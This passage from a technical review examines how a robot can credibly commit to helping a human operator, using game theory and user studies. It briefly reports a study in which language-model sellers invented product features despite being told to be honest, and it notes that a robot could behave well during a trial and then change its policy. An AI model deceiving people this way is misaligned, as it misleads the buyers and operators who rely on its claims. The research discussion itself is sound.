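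Noise helps the human only up to a point. If $k$ is below about 1.07, the human's choice depends so little on $p$ that the robot does best by never assisting. The value $k = 2$ is only an illustration, and a designer would have to estimate $k$ from the operator's choices. Chen and colleagues study a related problem, in which the leader doesn't know the follower's costs and chooses some actions to learn about them. In the work cell, the robot could occasionally stay at the queue to see what the operator does next, but the operator would go without its help during the experiment.

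Quantal response allows for mistakes in choosing but still assumes that the human knows $p$. A commitment that doesn't change what the human believes only makes the robot lose points, however carefully the human chooses.

### Influence that wears off

Even an accurate model of the operator can go out of date. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, point out that robots designed as Stackelberg leaders usually model the human as always reacting to a given action in the same way. Their main example is an autonomous car that edges into a human driver's lane because it predicts that the driver will slow down. This works the first few times, but later the driver may speed up to pass the car or keep it from merging.

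Sagheb and colleagues' own method treats the human's strategy as something hidden that the robot's actions gradually change. The robot keeps a set of possible models of the human, updates how likely each is after every interaction, and plans for how its current action will affect both the human's next response and their later behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues show that several earlier methods, including Stackelberg ones, are simplified versions of this method.

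Two user studies compared the new method with earlier ones. In one, 11 people interacted with a drone, and in the other, 20 people drove a simulated car next to an autonomous one. Over more than 25 interactions, people learned to avoid or ignore robots that used the earlier methods, while the new method kept its influence better. The groups were small, but the studies directly tested an assumption behind most Stackelberg planners, that a robot's influence on people lasts over repeated interactions.

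By comparison, the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues lasted 10 to 14 minutes each. The researchers saw no sign that participants had begun to reason about the program's rules, though they noted that this was possible and would have reduced the program's advantage. A longer experiment might have found such signs, especially if participants could also have seen what the program was doing.

The loss of influence may have something to do with credibility. A car that edges into a lane threatens a collision unless the human driver brakes. If the car always backs off when the driver speeds up, a driver who tries it once learns that the threat was empty. Ignoring the car is then a better reply than braking, and the planner's mistake was to rely on a threat that the car would not carry out. A robot that always kept its promise to assist would be less likely to lose influence as operators gained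 experience, because an operator who tested the promise would find that it was true.

That can't be the whole explanation, since people may also change their behaviour because they are bored or annoyed, or because they have found a way around a robot that does exactly what it said. Sagheb and colleagues count a robot as influential if it changes the human's behaviour in a way that increases the robot's reward. By that definition, a robot could stay influential for years even if its partner never had good reason to believe it.

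### Who people want to lead

In a factory, the operator's wishes matter too, because people who dislike a robot's leadership may work around it. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, asked 24 people to assemble Lego kits with a PR2 robot and a human assistant. There were eight kits, and someone had to fetch and then build each one. The robot could only fetch. Each participant worked under three arrangements:

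- the participant assigned all the jobs
- the participant chose their own jobs and the robot assigned the rest
- the robot assigned everything

The robot decided the order of the jobs in all three conditions. When it also assigned them, planning took 30 seconds, compared with 108 seconds when participants chose only their own jobs and 315 seconds when they assigned everything. Assembly was also faster, at 520 seconds compared with 564 and 582 seconds, respectively.

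In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. One participant said that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". Another, who preferred to assign the jobs, found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

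These participants preferred to follow, but the study doesn't show that they believed the robot more when it led. After each trial they rated whether the robot was trustworthy and whether they and the robot trusted each other. Neither rating differed significantly between the three arrangements, although ratings of the robot's intelligence and the team's performance did. The experiment also couldn't show whether people would follow by choice, because a scheduling program assigned everyone's start and finish times for each job.

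Other researchers have let the robot adapt to what each person wants. The planner that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues tested in simulation initially treats the human as likely to follow. It revises this estimate as it observes the person's work, and it penalizes assigning jobs to someone who prefers to lead. If the person makes many mistakes, the planner takes the lead back.

*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) then tested the approach with a real Fetch robot and 48 people, nearly all of them students. Each participant had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of coloured blocks and then reproduced it with the robot, using a sheet that left some colours uncertain. Both partners could choose their own blocks or assign blocks to each other through a tablet. Participants did one pattern alone and three with the robot.

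In interviews afterwards, 17 people said they preferred to lead and 20 preferred to collaborate while leading slightly. Only seven leaned towards following, and four fitted none of these groups. Yet trust in the robot had risen during the session. In the trust questionnaire, participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was, whether it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall.

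Trusting a robot and wanting to follow it seem to be separate. In the Lego study, people preferred the robot's leadership but didn't rate the robot as significantly more trustworthy. In the block study, people came to trust the robot more, but most still wanted to lead.

The two studies reach different conclusions about who should lead, and the difficulty of the planning may explain much of the difference. Assigning sixteen fetching and building jobs among three workers is hard and tedious, and the robot did it ten times as fast as the participants. Placing blocks from memory is easier to plan, and the robot moved the blocks noticeably more slowly than its partners. Even in the block task, people chose fewer blocks for themselves on the hardest pattern and left more decisions to the robot. Some also said they would hand over more of the work if the task were longer or the blocks farther apart.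 Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but this advice seems too general given the later results.

Noormohammadi-Asl, Smith and Dautenhahn (2024) report on the planner's side of the same user study in *To Lead or to Follow?* and conclude that the planner improved team performance while taking people's preferences into account. This is a good argument for letting leadership change during a task. But if the robot can take back the lead whenever the human performs badly, it isn't committed to following the human.

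Both user studies recruited mainly from universities, and each participant spent about 90 minutes in the laboratory. Gombolay and colleagues note that their participants' livelihoods weren't at risk from robots. People who work with such a machine every day and might lose their jobs to it could well give different answers.

### Telling belief from compliance

People may also follow a machine because refusing is difficult. In the block study, a participant who wanted to reject a job from the robot had to mark it as done on the tablet and then mark it as returned. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues deliberately made rejection awkward to give the robot more authority, so the number of jobs people accepted partly reflects the design of the tablet's menu. Some warehouse workers have even less choice. At DHL, according to the same paper, robots direct people to where they should pick up the next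 item.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes an on-screen task in which a person and a robot turned a table together. If the person tried to turn it towards the worse of two goals, the table didn't move. In one condition, the person then saw a message that the two had tried to turn it in different directions. In another, the robot told the person which way to turn it. People were generally more likely to give way after a spoken command than when the robot said nothing. Speech clearly helped the robot to lead, but the participants could also see that the table wouldn't move until they agreed.

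In the work cell, even an operator's free choices don't reveal what the operator believes. The quantal response formula depends only on the product $k(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the probability the operator assigns to the robot assisting. An operator who starts the joint job 69 per cent of the time has a product of 0.8. That operator could be 90 per cent sure the robot will assist and choose carelessly ($k=1$), or be only 60 per cent sure and choose more carefully ($k=4$). At $k=2$, an operator who is certain that the robot will stay at its queue still starts the joint job 12 per cent of the time.

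An experimenter could separate belief from carelessness by changing the reward. If the joint job is worth $v$ points to the operator when the robot helps, the operator expects $qv$ from starting it and $1-q$ from working alone. A noisy chooser picks each option half the time when the two are equal, whatever the value of $k$. The experimenter would therefore vary $v$ until the operator starts the joint job half the time, and then calculate

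$$q=\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

An operator who reaches that point at a reward of 0.25 believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot will come. One who needs a reward of 4 puts the chance at 20 per cent. The method assumes that the operator cares only about the points, so a strong liking or dislike for working with robots would distort the estimate. The robot would also need something to gain by staying at its queue, because otherwise the operator could expect it to come without believing that a commitment bound it to do so.

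## Whether the human can observe the commitment

A commitment can change what the human does only if the human learns of it in time. To isolate this condition, suppose that before each job the robot locks itself into either assisting or staying at its queue, and can't change until the job is over. A lamp at the bench shows the human which it has chosen. If the lamp is always right, the robot's best choice is to lock itself into assisting. The human then starts the joint job, and the payoffs are 3 for the robot and 1 for the human, as in the Stackelberg equilibrium with a single action.

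### A lamp that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose that the lamp shows the wrong action 10 per cent of the time. Bagwell (1995) pointed out in *Commitment and observability in games* that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He dropped only the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

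His argument concerns pure strategies. Suppose the human is certain that the robot has locked itself into assisting. The human will then start the joint job whatever the lamp shows, because they will conclude that a "queue" signal is wrong. But in that case the robot gets 4 from its queue and only 3 from assisting, so it will choose its queue. Certain assistance therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

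In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the robot stays at its queue and the human works alone. A human who is certain that the robot is at its queue dismisses every "assist" signal as a fault, so the robot gets 2 from staying and 1 from assisting and has no reason to change. The equilibrium payoffs, 2 for the robot and 1 for the human, are the same as they would be without the lamp. The same argument holds even if the lamp is wrong only one time in a million.

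Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. To find the mixed equilibria in the work cell, let $p$ be the probability that the robot locks itself into assisting, $a$ the probability that the human starts the joint job after seeing "assist", and $b$ the probability that the human starts it after seeing "queue". The robot expects

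$$1+2(0.9a+0.1b)\ \text{ from assisting and }\ 2+2(0.1a+0.9b)\ \text{ from its queue.}$$

It will randomise only if these are equal, which requires $1.6(a-b)=1$, or $a-b=0.625$. The human must therefore respond to the lamp, but not follow it every time.

The human updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. After "assist", the joint job is at least as good as working alone if $0.9p\ge 0.1(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p\ge 0.1$. After "queue", the condition is $0.1p\ge 0.9(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p\ge 0.9$. The human is indifferent, and so willing to randomise, only when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. If $p$ is 0.9, the human always starts the joint job after "assist", so $a=1$ and $b=0.375$. If $p$ is 0.1, the human never starts it after "queue", so $b=0$ and $a=0.625$.

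| Equilibrium | Robot assists | Human joins after "assist" | Human joins after "queue" | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 10% | 62.5% | never | 2.125 | 0.9 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 90% | always | 37.5% | 2.875 | 0.9 |

In the last row, for example, the robot expects $1+2(0.9+0.1\times 0.375)=2.875$ from assisting. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.1, its payoff in that equilibrium is

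$$3-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which approaches 3 as the lamp improves. At an error rate of 1 per cent it is 2.99.

The work cell has the same structure as Bagwell's example, whose payoffs Turocy (2016) lists in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The robot's payoffs are the leader's minus 2, and the human's differ from the follower's only by amounts the human can't influence. Turocy computed the equilibria for many levels of signal accuracy and found that the equilibrium with high commitment exists only if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time (or, equivalently, wrong so often that the follower can reverse it). For larger groups, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, for almost all payoffs, some subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game survives approximately when the noise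 is small.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Having three equilibria is a problem for a designer because the robot's payoff ranges from 2 to 2.875 across them. The high-commitment equilibrium also depends on a rather strange choice by the human. After "queue", the human must start the joint job 37.5 per cent of the time, a figure that comes from the robot's payoffs. But the human is indifferent between the two jobs at that point, so has no reason to choose 37.5 per cent over, say, 20 per cent.

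Van Damme and Hurkens support their equilibrium with a theory of how rational players would select among several equilibria. However, Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examined Bagwell's example under many different learning and evolutionary processes. Almost all of these processes could end in the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage, and many could end only there. If a robot learns by trial and error while its operator adapts to it, the two might therefore settle on working separately even with a good lamp.

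Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, raise a different objection to Bagwell. They argue that commitment loses its value only if the follower has no use for information about the leader's move, and that this requires the follower to be certain what the leader will do. Real followers nearly always have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality.

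In the work cell, an operator who thinks the robot is between 10 and 90 per cent likely to assist should follow the lamp. The robot then gets $1+2\times 0.9=2.8$ from assisting and $2+2\times 0.1=2.2$ from its queue, so it does better by assisting. Bagwell's equilibrium requires the operator to be so sure the robot is at its queue that a lamp with 90 per cent accuracy can't change the operator's mind. That seems unlikely for a new operator, but more plausible for one whom the robot has left alone with a panel many times.

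The designer can also avoid the problem without a better lamp. Bagwell's robot chooses afresh before each job, and the operator learns of the choice only from the lamp. If the designer instead binds the robot to assist on every job, and the operator knows this, the operator starts the joint job even when the lamp wrongly shows "queue", and the robot gets its full 3 points. But the robot's policy is harder to show to the operator than its current mode.

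### Students, stickers and envelopes

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's claim at Humboldt University in Berlin. The leader's payoffs were the robot's multiplied by 1.60 German marks, and the follower faced the same incentives as the human in the work cell. The leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. Then the leader drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, chose, and only then opened the envelope. Nobody could change a sticker, so the commitment was binding, and the follower was unsure only whether the outside of the envelope showed it correctly.

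Each of the three main sessions had 20 leaders and 20 followers who played five rounds, each with a new partner. The table shows how many leaders chose the action that corresponds to assisting.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In the first round, 10 per cent noise discouraged leaders from committing, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but they moved towards the Stackelberg action with experience. In an extra session with 10 per cent noise and ten rounds, 3 of 11 leaders chose it at first and 9 at the end. The decline without noise was probably due to boredom, since Huck and Müller saw participants tire of a game they had understood by the second round.

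The followers' behaviour explains the trend. In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and always make the choice that corresponds to working alone. In the noisy sessions, followers who saw the Stackelberg signal made that choice in only 16 of 212 cases. They believed the signal, and leaders learned that committing benefited them.

The leaders' final choices are consistent with the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens, in which 90 per cent of leaders commit when the noise is 10 per cent. There is less evidence on followers, because they are supposed to randomise when they see the other signal, and few of them saw it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people tend to believe a signal that is usually right.

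*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) tests another kind of imperfect observation, in which the follower sees the leader's move either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the move, as theory predicts, but they did not use their full advantage. Followers who saw a leader exploit its position tended to produce slightly more than their best response, which reduced the leader's profit. Müller and colleagues interpret this as punishment for departing from an equal outcome. An operator who can see exactly how little help a robot has committed to might react the same way.

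Together, these experiments are good evidence that commitment can still be valuable to people when the signal is slightly unreliable. However, the Berlin students knew the exact error rate, the leader's payoffs, and that the sticker could not change, and they saw the truth after every round. An operator on a first shift with a robot is more like a student in the first round than in the tenth, and may not know any of these things.

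### When looking takes effort

Even a perfect lamp is useless if the operator doesn't look at it. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain why even a tiny cost of looking can destroy the value of commitment. If the leader always makes the same choice, the follower can predict it and has no reason to look. But then the leader can change its choice without the follower noticing. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds the same effect in many standard games, including the Stackelberg game, although the value of commitment returns when the players' choices are noisy, as in the quantal response model.

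Suppose that checking a perfect lamp takes 0.05 points off the operator's payoff. There is again a pure equilibrium in which the operator never looks and works alone, and the robot gets 2. In a mixed equilibrium that is better for the robot, the robot assists 95 per cent of the time, and the operator checks the lamp half the time and otherwise starts the joint job without looking. The operator expects $1-0.05=0.95$ from checking and 0.95 from starting without looking. The robot gets 3 from assisting. It would also average 3 from working on its queue, getting 2 when the operator checks and 4 when the operator doesn't. Spot checks are therefore enough to make assisting worthwhile, provided that the robot can't tell when they will happen.

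Morgan and Várdy also find a case in which a small cost of observing does not reduce the value of commitment. In a tournament, such as a long jump, the second player can pay to see how well the first player did, but not how hard that player tried. Luck affects the result, so the result is worth seeing even if the effort was predictable. Similarly, if the lamp at the bench also showed how many seconds the robot would take to arrive, which varies from job to job, operators might have a reason to look at it every time, and so might notice if the robot was not coming.

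### Learning a commitment from past jobs

Without a lamp, the operator has to judge the robot by what it has done before. In practice, this is the only way to observe a mixed commitment, because a single act cannot show a probability. If the robot assists once, it might always assist, assist half the time, or rarely assist. If it stays away once, the operator can rule out only that it always assists. A single job can therefore refute a commitment to assist on every job, but not a commitment to assist half the time.

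An operator needs many observations to estimate the robot's rate of assistance precisely. If the true rate were one half, the operator would have to watch almost 10,000 jobs to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Yet at the leader's best mixed commitment, even a small error in this estimate changes the human's choice.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, analyse this situation. The follower sees $N$ independent choices by the leader, takes the observed frequencies as the leader's strategy and best responds to them. In the work cell, an operator who does this starts the joint job if the robot has assisted in at least half of the jobs observed. Suppose the robot assists half the time and $N$ is odd, so that a tie is impossible. By symmetry, the observed share is below one half in half of all cases, and the human then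 works alone. The robot expects

$$2-0.5+2\times 0.5=2.5,$$

a full point less than the 3.5 it would get if the human knew the true probability. A longer record doesn't help. After 1,001 jobs, the observed share will be very close to one half, but it will still be on the wrong side of it half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that, in games where the leader has two actions, some of this loss remains however long the record, if the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops suddenly at that point.

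They recommend moving the commitment slightly away from the point of indifference, and by less as the number of observed jobs grows. For example, if the robot assists 60 per cent of the time, it has a 0.846 probability of assisting in at least 13 of 25 observed jobs, and its expected payoff is $2-0.6+2\times 0.846=3.09$. The table shows other commitments, also with 25 observed jobs.

| Robot assists | Robot's payoff if human knows the rate | Human joins after 25 observations | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
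|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 85% | 3.09 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 98% | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The robot's best commitment here is to assist about 70 per cent of the time, but it gains only 0.27 points over always assisting, and the human loses 0.31. The gain also depends on having 25 observations; with just one, always assisting is best for the robot. Muthukumar and Sahai note that a leader whose best commitment is a pure strategy needs no correction, because every observation shows the same action.

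They also tested random security games with five targets, where the usual Stackelberg commitment performed badly on average and the adjusted one did much better. A leader could in principle also gain if the follower misjudged its strategy, but they prove that any gain beyond the Stackelberg payoff shrinks towards zero as the record grows. This is only partly reassuring for the operator, because their model assumes that the leader's past choices are drawn from the strategy it will use next and that the follower is sure of this. A robot that assisted reliably during a trial period and then changed its policy would violate that assumption.

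A short record can still help an operator who only has to choose between the two jobs. A robot that assists at most half the time has at most about a 3 per cent chance of assisting on five jobs in a row, so five successes are fairly strong evidence that the joint job is worth starting. They are weak evidence that the robot always assists, since a robot that fails one time in twenty has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even 59 times in a row. The reputation from such a record may also give the robot an incentive to keep its commitment.

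### Making a plan visible

Instead of waiting for a record, designers can have the robot show what it is about to do, for example by changing how it moves. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes predictable motion, which people expect if they already know the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets them work out the goal early. A legible arm usually exaggerates its path. In the work cell, it might swing wide towards the bench so the human could quickly see that it was not reaching for the next part in its queue.

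Exaggerating a robot's motion to make its goal legible takes time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied a system in which a person steers a robot that infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. Legible motion let users see which goal the robot had inferred, so they could leave the work to it sooner. Their effort fell by 27 per cent, but the average task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

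People seem to predict a robot's next action better from words than from movement. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. About 14 per cent of predictions were right with no signal, 44 per cent when the robot leaned or gestured, 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with speech and 88 per cent with text. Body movement made viewers more accurate but slightly less confident. Trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of signal, so a robot can make its next action easier to predict without making people trust it more.

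In the work cell, the high-commitment equilibrium requires a signal that is right at least 75 per cent of the time. Speech and text would meet this standard, but lights and body movement would not. The comparison is only rough, because the viewers had six possible answers and the operator has to distinguish only two actions. People probably also understood the signals better on video than they would in person. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested five messages from a wheeled robot, first in an online survey with 97 people and then with 139 visitors to a museum in Munich. On average, people understood 65 per cent of the messages online and 35 per cent in the museum.

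The robot announced a turn either with moving yellow lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which looked and pointed to the side and said "Turning left". Across both settings, 77 per cent of people understood the speech and gestures, compared with 33 per cent for the lights. When red lights signalled an error, 77 per cent understood them, presumably because people already associate red with a fault. A lamp may therefore be enough to show that the robot has broken down, but an operator would need training to read one that shows what it will do next.

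Headsets and projectors can show a plan in more detail. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites a user study in which people worked faster and more accurately when a headset showed the robot's planned arm movements than when they saw the plan on an ordinary display. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an extended-reality display in which a semi-transparent copy of the robot appears where the arm will finish its movement. For a robot that is driving, a green line shows the overall route, which the software calculates once, and a blue line shows the local path, which it recalculates continuously. The blue line can accurately show the robot's current plan and still change a second later, because showing the plan does not commit the robot to it.

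### Seeing a movement and seeing a policy

In the work cell, most of these displays would also come too late. The operator has to clear the parts before the robot leaves its queue, so when the operator decides, there is no movement towards the bench to make legible and perhaps no planned path to draw. The operator needs to know whether the robot will come if the parts are clear. That depends on the robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Speech and text can express such a condition, but Cohen and colleagues and Schreiter and colleagues tested simpler messages about what the robot was doing or was about to do. An operator might also understand a statement of the policy but have no evidence that it is true.

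A record of past jobs is evidence about the robot's policy, but only for the situations the record covers. Suppose the robot comes when its queue is short and stays away when its queue is long, and the queue was short for 20 of the last 25 jobs. The robot assisted on 80 per cent of those jobs, so an operator who relies on the average will start the joint job every time, even when the queue is long and the robot will not come. Sorting the record by queue length would reveal the pattern, because the robot stayed away on all five jobs with a long queue.

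This works only if someone has recorded the condition that matters. With a learned policy, the condition may not be written down anywhere, and finding it could require inspecting the neural network. An operator with limited time to watch the robot should therefore pay most attention to the jobs on which it had the most to gain by staying at its queue. A few successes with a long queue are much stronger evidence than twenty with a short one that the robot comes even when its own work is waiting.

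## Ways to bind the machine to its commitment

A record of past help doesn't stop the robot from staying at its queue on the next job. Staying gains the robot 1 point, so a commitment device has to either remove that option or attach a penalty of more than 1 point to it. The device must be in place before the human starts, and the human has to know that it is.

### Locks and completed acts

Suppose the operator presses a switch before clearing the parts. The switch locks the feeder that supplies the robot's queue, and the lock opens when a sensor detects a fastened panel. This is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents one action until another has taken place. The robot can no longer earn 4 points by staying away, because its queue would be stopped. But the interlock doesn't physically move the arm to the bench, so it works only if a stopped queue takes more than 1 point from the robot and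 the planner's score includes that loss.

A latch that grips the arm at the bench keeps the robot from leaving halfway through the job, but it takes effect too late to ensure that the robot comes to the bench.

Physical commitment in a work cell is never fully irreversible. If the sensor misses a fastened panel, the queue stays locked, so somebody must be able to open the lock by hand, and that person can also release the robot from its commitment. An arm that works near people also needs an emergency stop, because it could trap a hand if it couldn't let go.

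Designers can sometimes do without a lock by changing the order of the work. If the robot first sets up a stand that holds the panel, it has given up its 1 point before the human clears anything, and the human can see the stand. The robot then bears the risk, because it gets only 1 point if the human works alone. Many joint jobs don't allow this, because the robot has to help while the human works. But if the robot can do even half of its share beforehand, the temptation drops to half a point, so every other device has less to offset.

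### Reputation

A robot that leaves the human alone with a panel today may find that the human works alone tomorrow. Suppose the two play the work-cell game without end, and the human starts the joint job until the robot first fails to come, then works alone for good. Let $\delta$ be the robot's discount factor, the weight that its score gives to a point in the next job compared with a point now. Keeping the promise earns 3 points in every job. Breaking it earns 4 points once and 2 in every later job. The promise therefore holds if

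$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $3\ge 4-2\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least one half. The human's commitment needs no enforcement, because working alone is the human's best reply to a robot that stays at its queue.

The discount factor also accounts for the chance that the game will end. If the planner values all points equally, but each job has a probability $\delta$ of being followed by another, the robot must expect at least one more job with this operator. The arrangement fails if both sides know which job is the last. The robot would stay away on that job, so the human would work alone. The robot would then have nothing to lose on the job before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job.

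The robot needs a higher discount factor $\delta$ to keep its commitment if the operator forgives breaches. If the operator works alone for only two jobs after a breach and then tries again, the robot gains 1 point now and loses $\delta+\delta^2$ later, so $\delta$ must be at least about 0.62. If the punishment lasts only one job, no discount factor below 1 is enough. If the punishment is permanent and the robot does half its share in advance, a discount factor of one third is enough.

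Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, dropped the requirement that the leader keep meeting the same follower. Their leader faces a long series of followers, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. The followers think there is some small chance that the leader is a type that always takes the same action. Fudenberg and Levine proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, a patient enough leader then gets almost as much as it would by publicly committing to that action.

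The argument is easy to follow in the work cell. Suppose each new operator gives a 1 per cent chance to the robot being built to assist every time. An operator works alone only if the total chance of assistance seems to be below one half. If the robot comes to the bench anyway, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability of the committed type, from 1 per cent to over 2, then over 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After six such surprises, every later operator starts the joint job. A robot that always assists therefore gets 1 point at most six times and 3 points otherwise. Even if all six come at the beginning, its average payoff per job, with later jobs discounted, is at least

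$$3-2\,(1-\delta^6).$$

That is 2.88 when $\delta$ is 0.99, compared with 2 for a robot that nobody believes. It falls to 2.06 when $\delta$ is 0.9 and to 1.03 when $\delta$ is 0.5, so building a reputation takes far more patience than keeping one.

The robot builds this reputation by coming to the bench even when the operator works alone, which spoils the solo job. A less disruptive robot would come only when the parts were clear. But an operator who worked alone would then see it at its queue, where a robot that never helps would also be, so nobody would learn whether it helps. A factory could get around this by having a supervisor start a few joint jobs in front of new staff.

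Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. A robot has neither by nature. A planner that maximises the score of one job at a time has a discount factor of zero. A planner that counts later jobs but treats the operator's behaviour as fixed is no better, because it doesn't account for the operator refusing later jobs in response to a breach.

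Reputation is also complicated by the robot's identity, because a policy earns the reputation but operators attach it to a machine or a brand. After a software update, the same arm may run a policy with no record, and operators will keep trusting it until it fails them. A planner whose objective counts only results before its replacement also has a known last job. If operators change every shift and don't share their records, the robot's effective discount factor is the chance of meeting the same person again.

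Putting many copies on one shared record protects operators against a fault in one copy, but not against a policy that breaks its promises everywhere. With a shared record, the robot would lose every operator's trust after a breach in one cell. If there are $n$ cells, a single breach therefore gains 1 point and loses $n$ points in each later round. But copies that run the same planner would all breach at the same time, gaining $n$ points and losing $n$ points in each later round, which brings the requirement back to one half.

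### Penalties and bonds

A penalty works within a single job. If somebody detects a breach with probability $d$ and then takes $F$ points from the robot, breaking the promise by staying at the queue is worth $4-dF$ to the robot, and assisting is worth 3. The promise holds if $F$ is at least $1/d$, so the penalty must be at least 1 point if detection is certain and 10 points if one breach in ten is detected.

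Detection also produces false alarms. If a robot that did assist still gets the penalty with probability $f$, it expects $3-fF$ from keeping its promise, and the smallest penalty that works is

$$F=\frac{1}{d-f}.$$

| Breach detected | False alarm | Smallest penalty | Robot's payoff from keeping its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.25 | 2.875 |
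| 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 | 1 |

The third row has the same payoff as the equilibrium in which the lamp at the bench was wrong one time in ten. In the last row, the robot would do better without any commitment, since it gets 2 points when the human works alone. Raising the penalty doesn't help there. The device is worth having only if a breach is at least twice as likely as a kept promise to trigger the penalty.

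Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a complaint-based penalty for a simulated marketplace in which language models write product listings. The platform is the Stackelberg leader. It never learns whether a listing is true and sees only complaints, some of them made by mistake by satisfied buyers. The penalty applies only when complaints exceed a level of about 7.5 per cent, which protects honest sellers. Above that level, it grows with the seller's rating, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. In the paper's setting, a seller with the top rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating for the same excess of complaints.

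Penalties reduced false claims more than instructions did. When the models had to compete for sales, they invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings even though the prompt told them to be honest. They invented far fewer once doing so reduced their sales, but this depended on a second piece of software that, whenever a seller's rating fell, added to the prompt a request to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Stating the penalty rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction.

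A penalty that would be large enough for an ideal planner may not change what a real one does. If the work-cell planner maximises an explicit score, the designer can subtract $F$ from that score and the planner will respond at once. A learned policy responds only if its training included the penalty, or if something in the situation makes the penalty affect its choice. Fining the owner has no direct effect on either kind of planner, but it gives the owner a reason to install a better one, which may take months.

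A bond is a penalty that the leader hands over in advance. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives the example of a traffic game in which a player credibly commits to destroy more than 1 unit of its own payoff if it ignores a recommended action. A bond removes the need to collect the penalty afterwards, but somebody else must hold it and decide when the leader has forfeited it.

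### Commitments to pay

A forfeited bond can also go to the operator instead of being destroyed. If the operator receives 1 point whenever the robot fails to come, the joint job is worth 1 point to the operator either way. The operator then no longer needs to believe the robot, but does need to trust whoever pays the bond.

Leaders can also use payments as rewards. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. To induce a certain action, the leader must pay the follower the difference between the follower's payoff from their best alternative and their payoff from that action. In the work cell, a robot that stays at its queue can pay the human 1 point for clearing the parts. The human is then as well off as when working alone,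 and the robot gets $4-1=3$.

These are the same payoffs as under the commitment to assist, and the robot has the same incentive to break its commitment, since it would gain 1 point by not paying. But a third party can hold a payment in advance, which is impossible with an hour of the robot's future work, so the commitment is much easier to secure where the operator would accept a payment instead of help.

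The robot can also offer a small payment instead of threatening to spoil the solo job, as it did in its plain commitment. Suppose it commits to assist if the parts are clear, to stay at its queue if they aren't, and to give the human 0.01 points for each joint job the human starts. The human then gets 1.01 from the joint job and 1 from working alone, and the robot gets 2.99.

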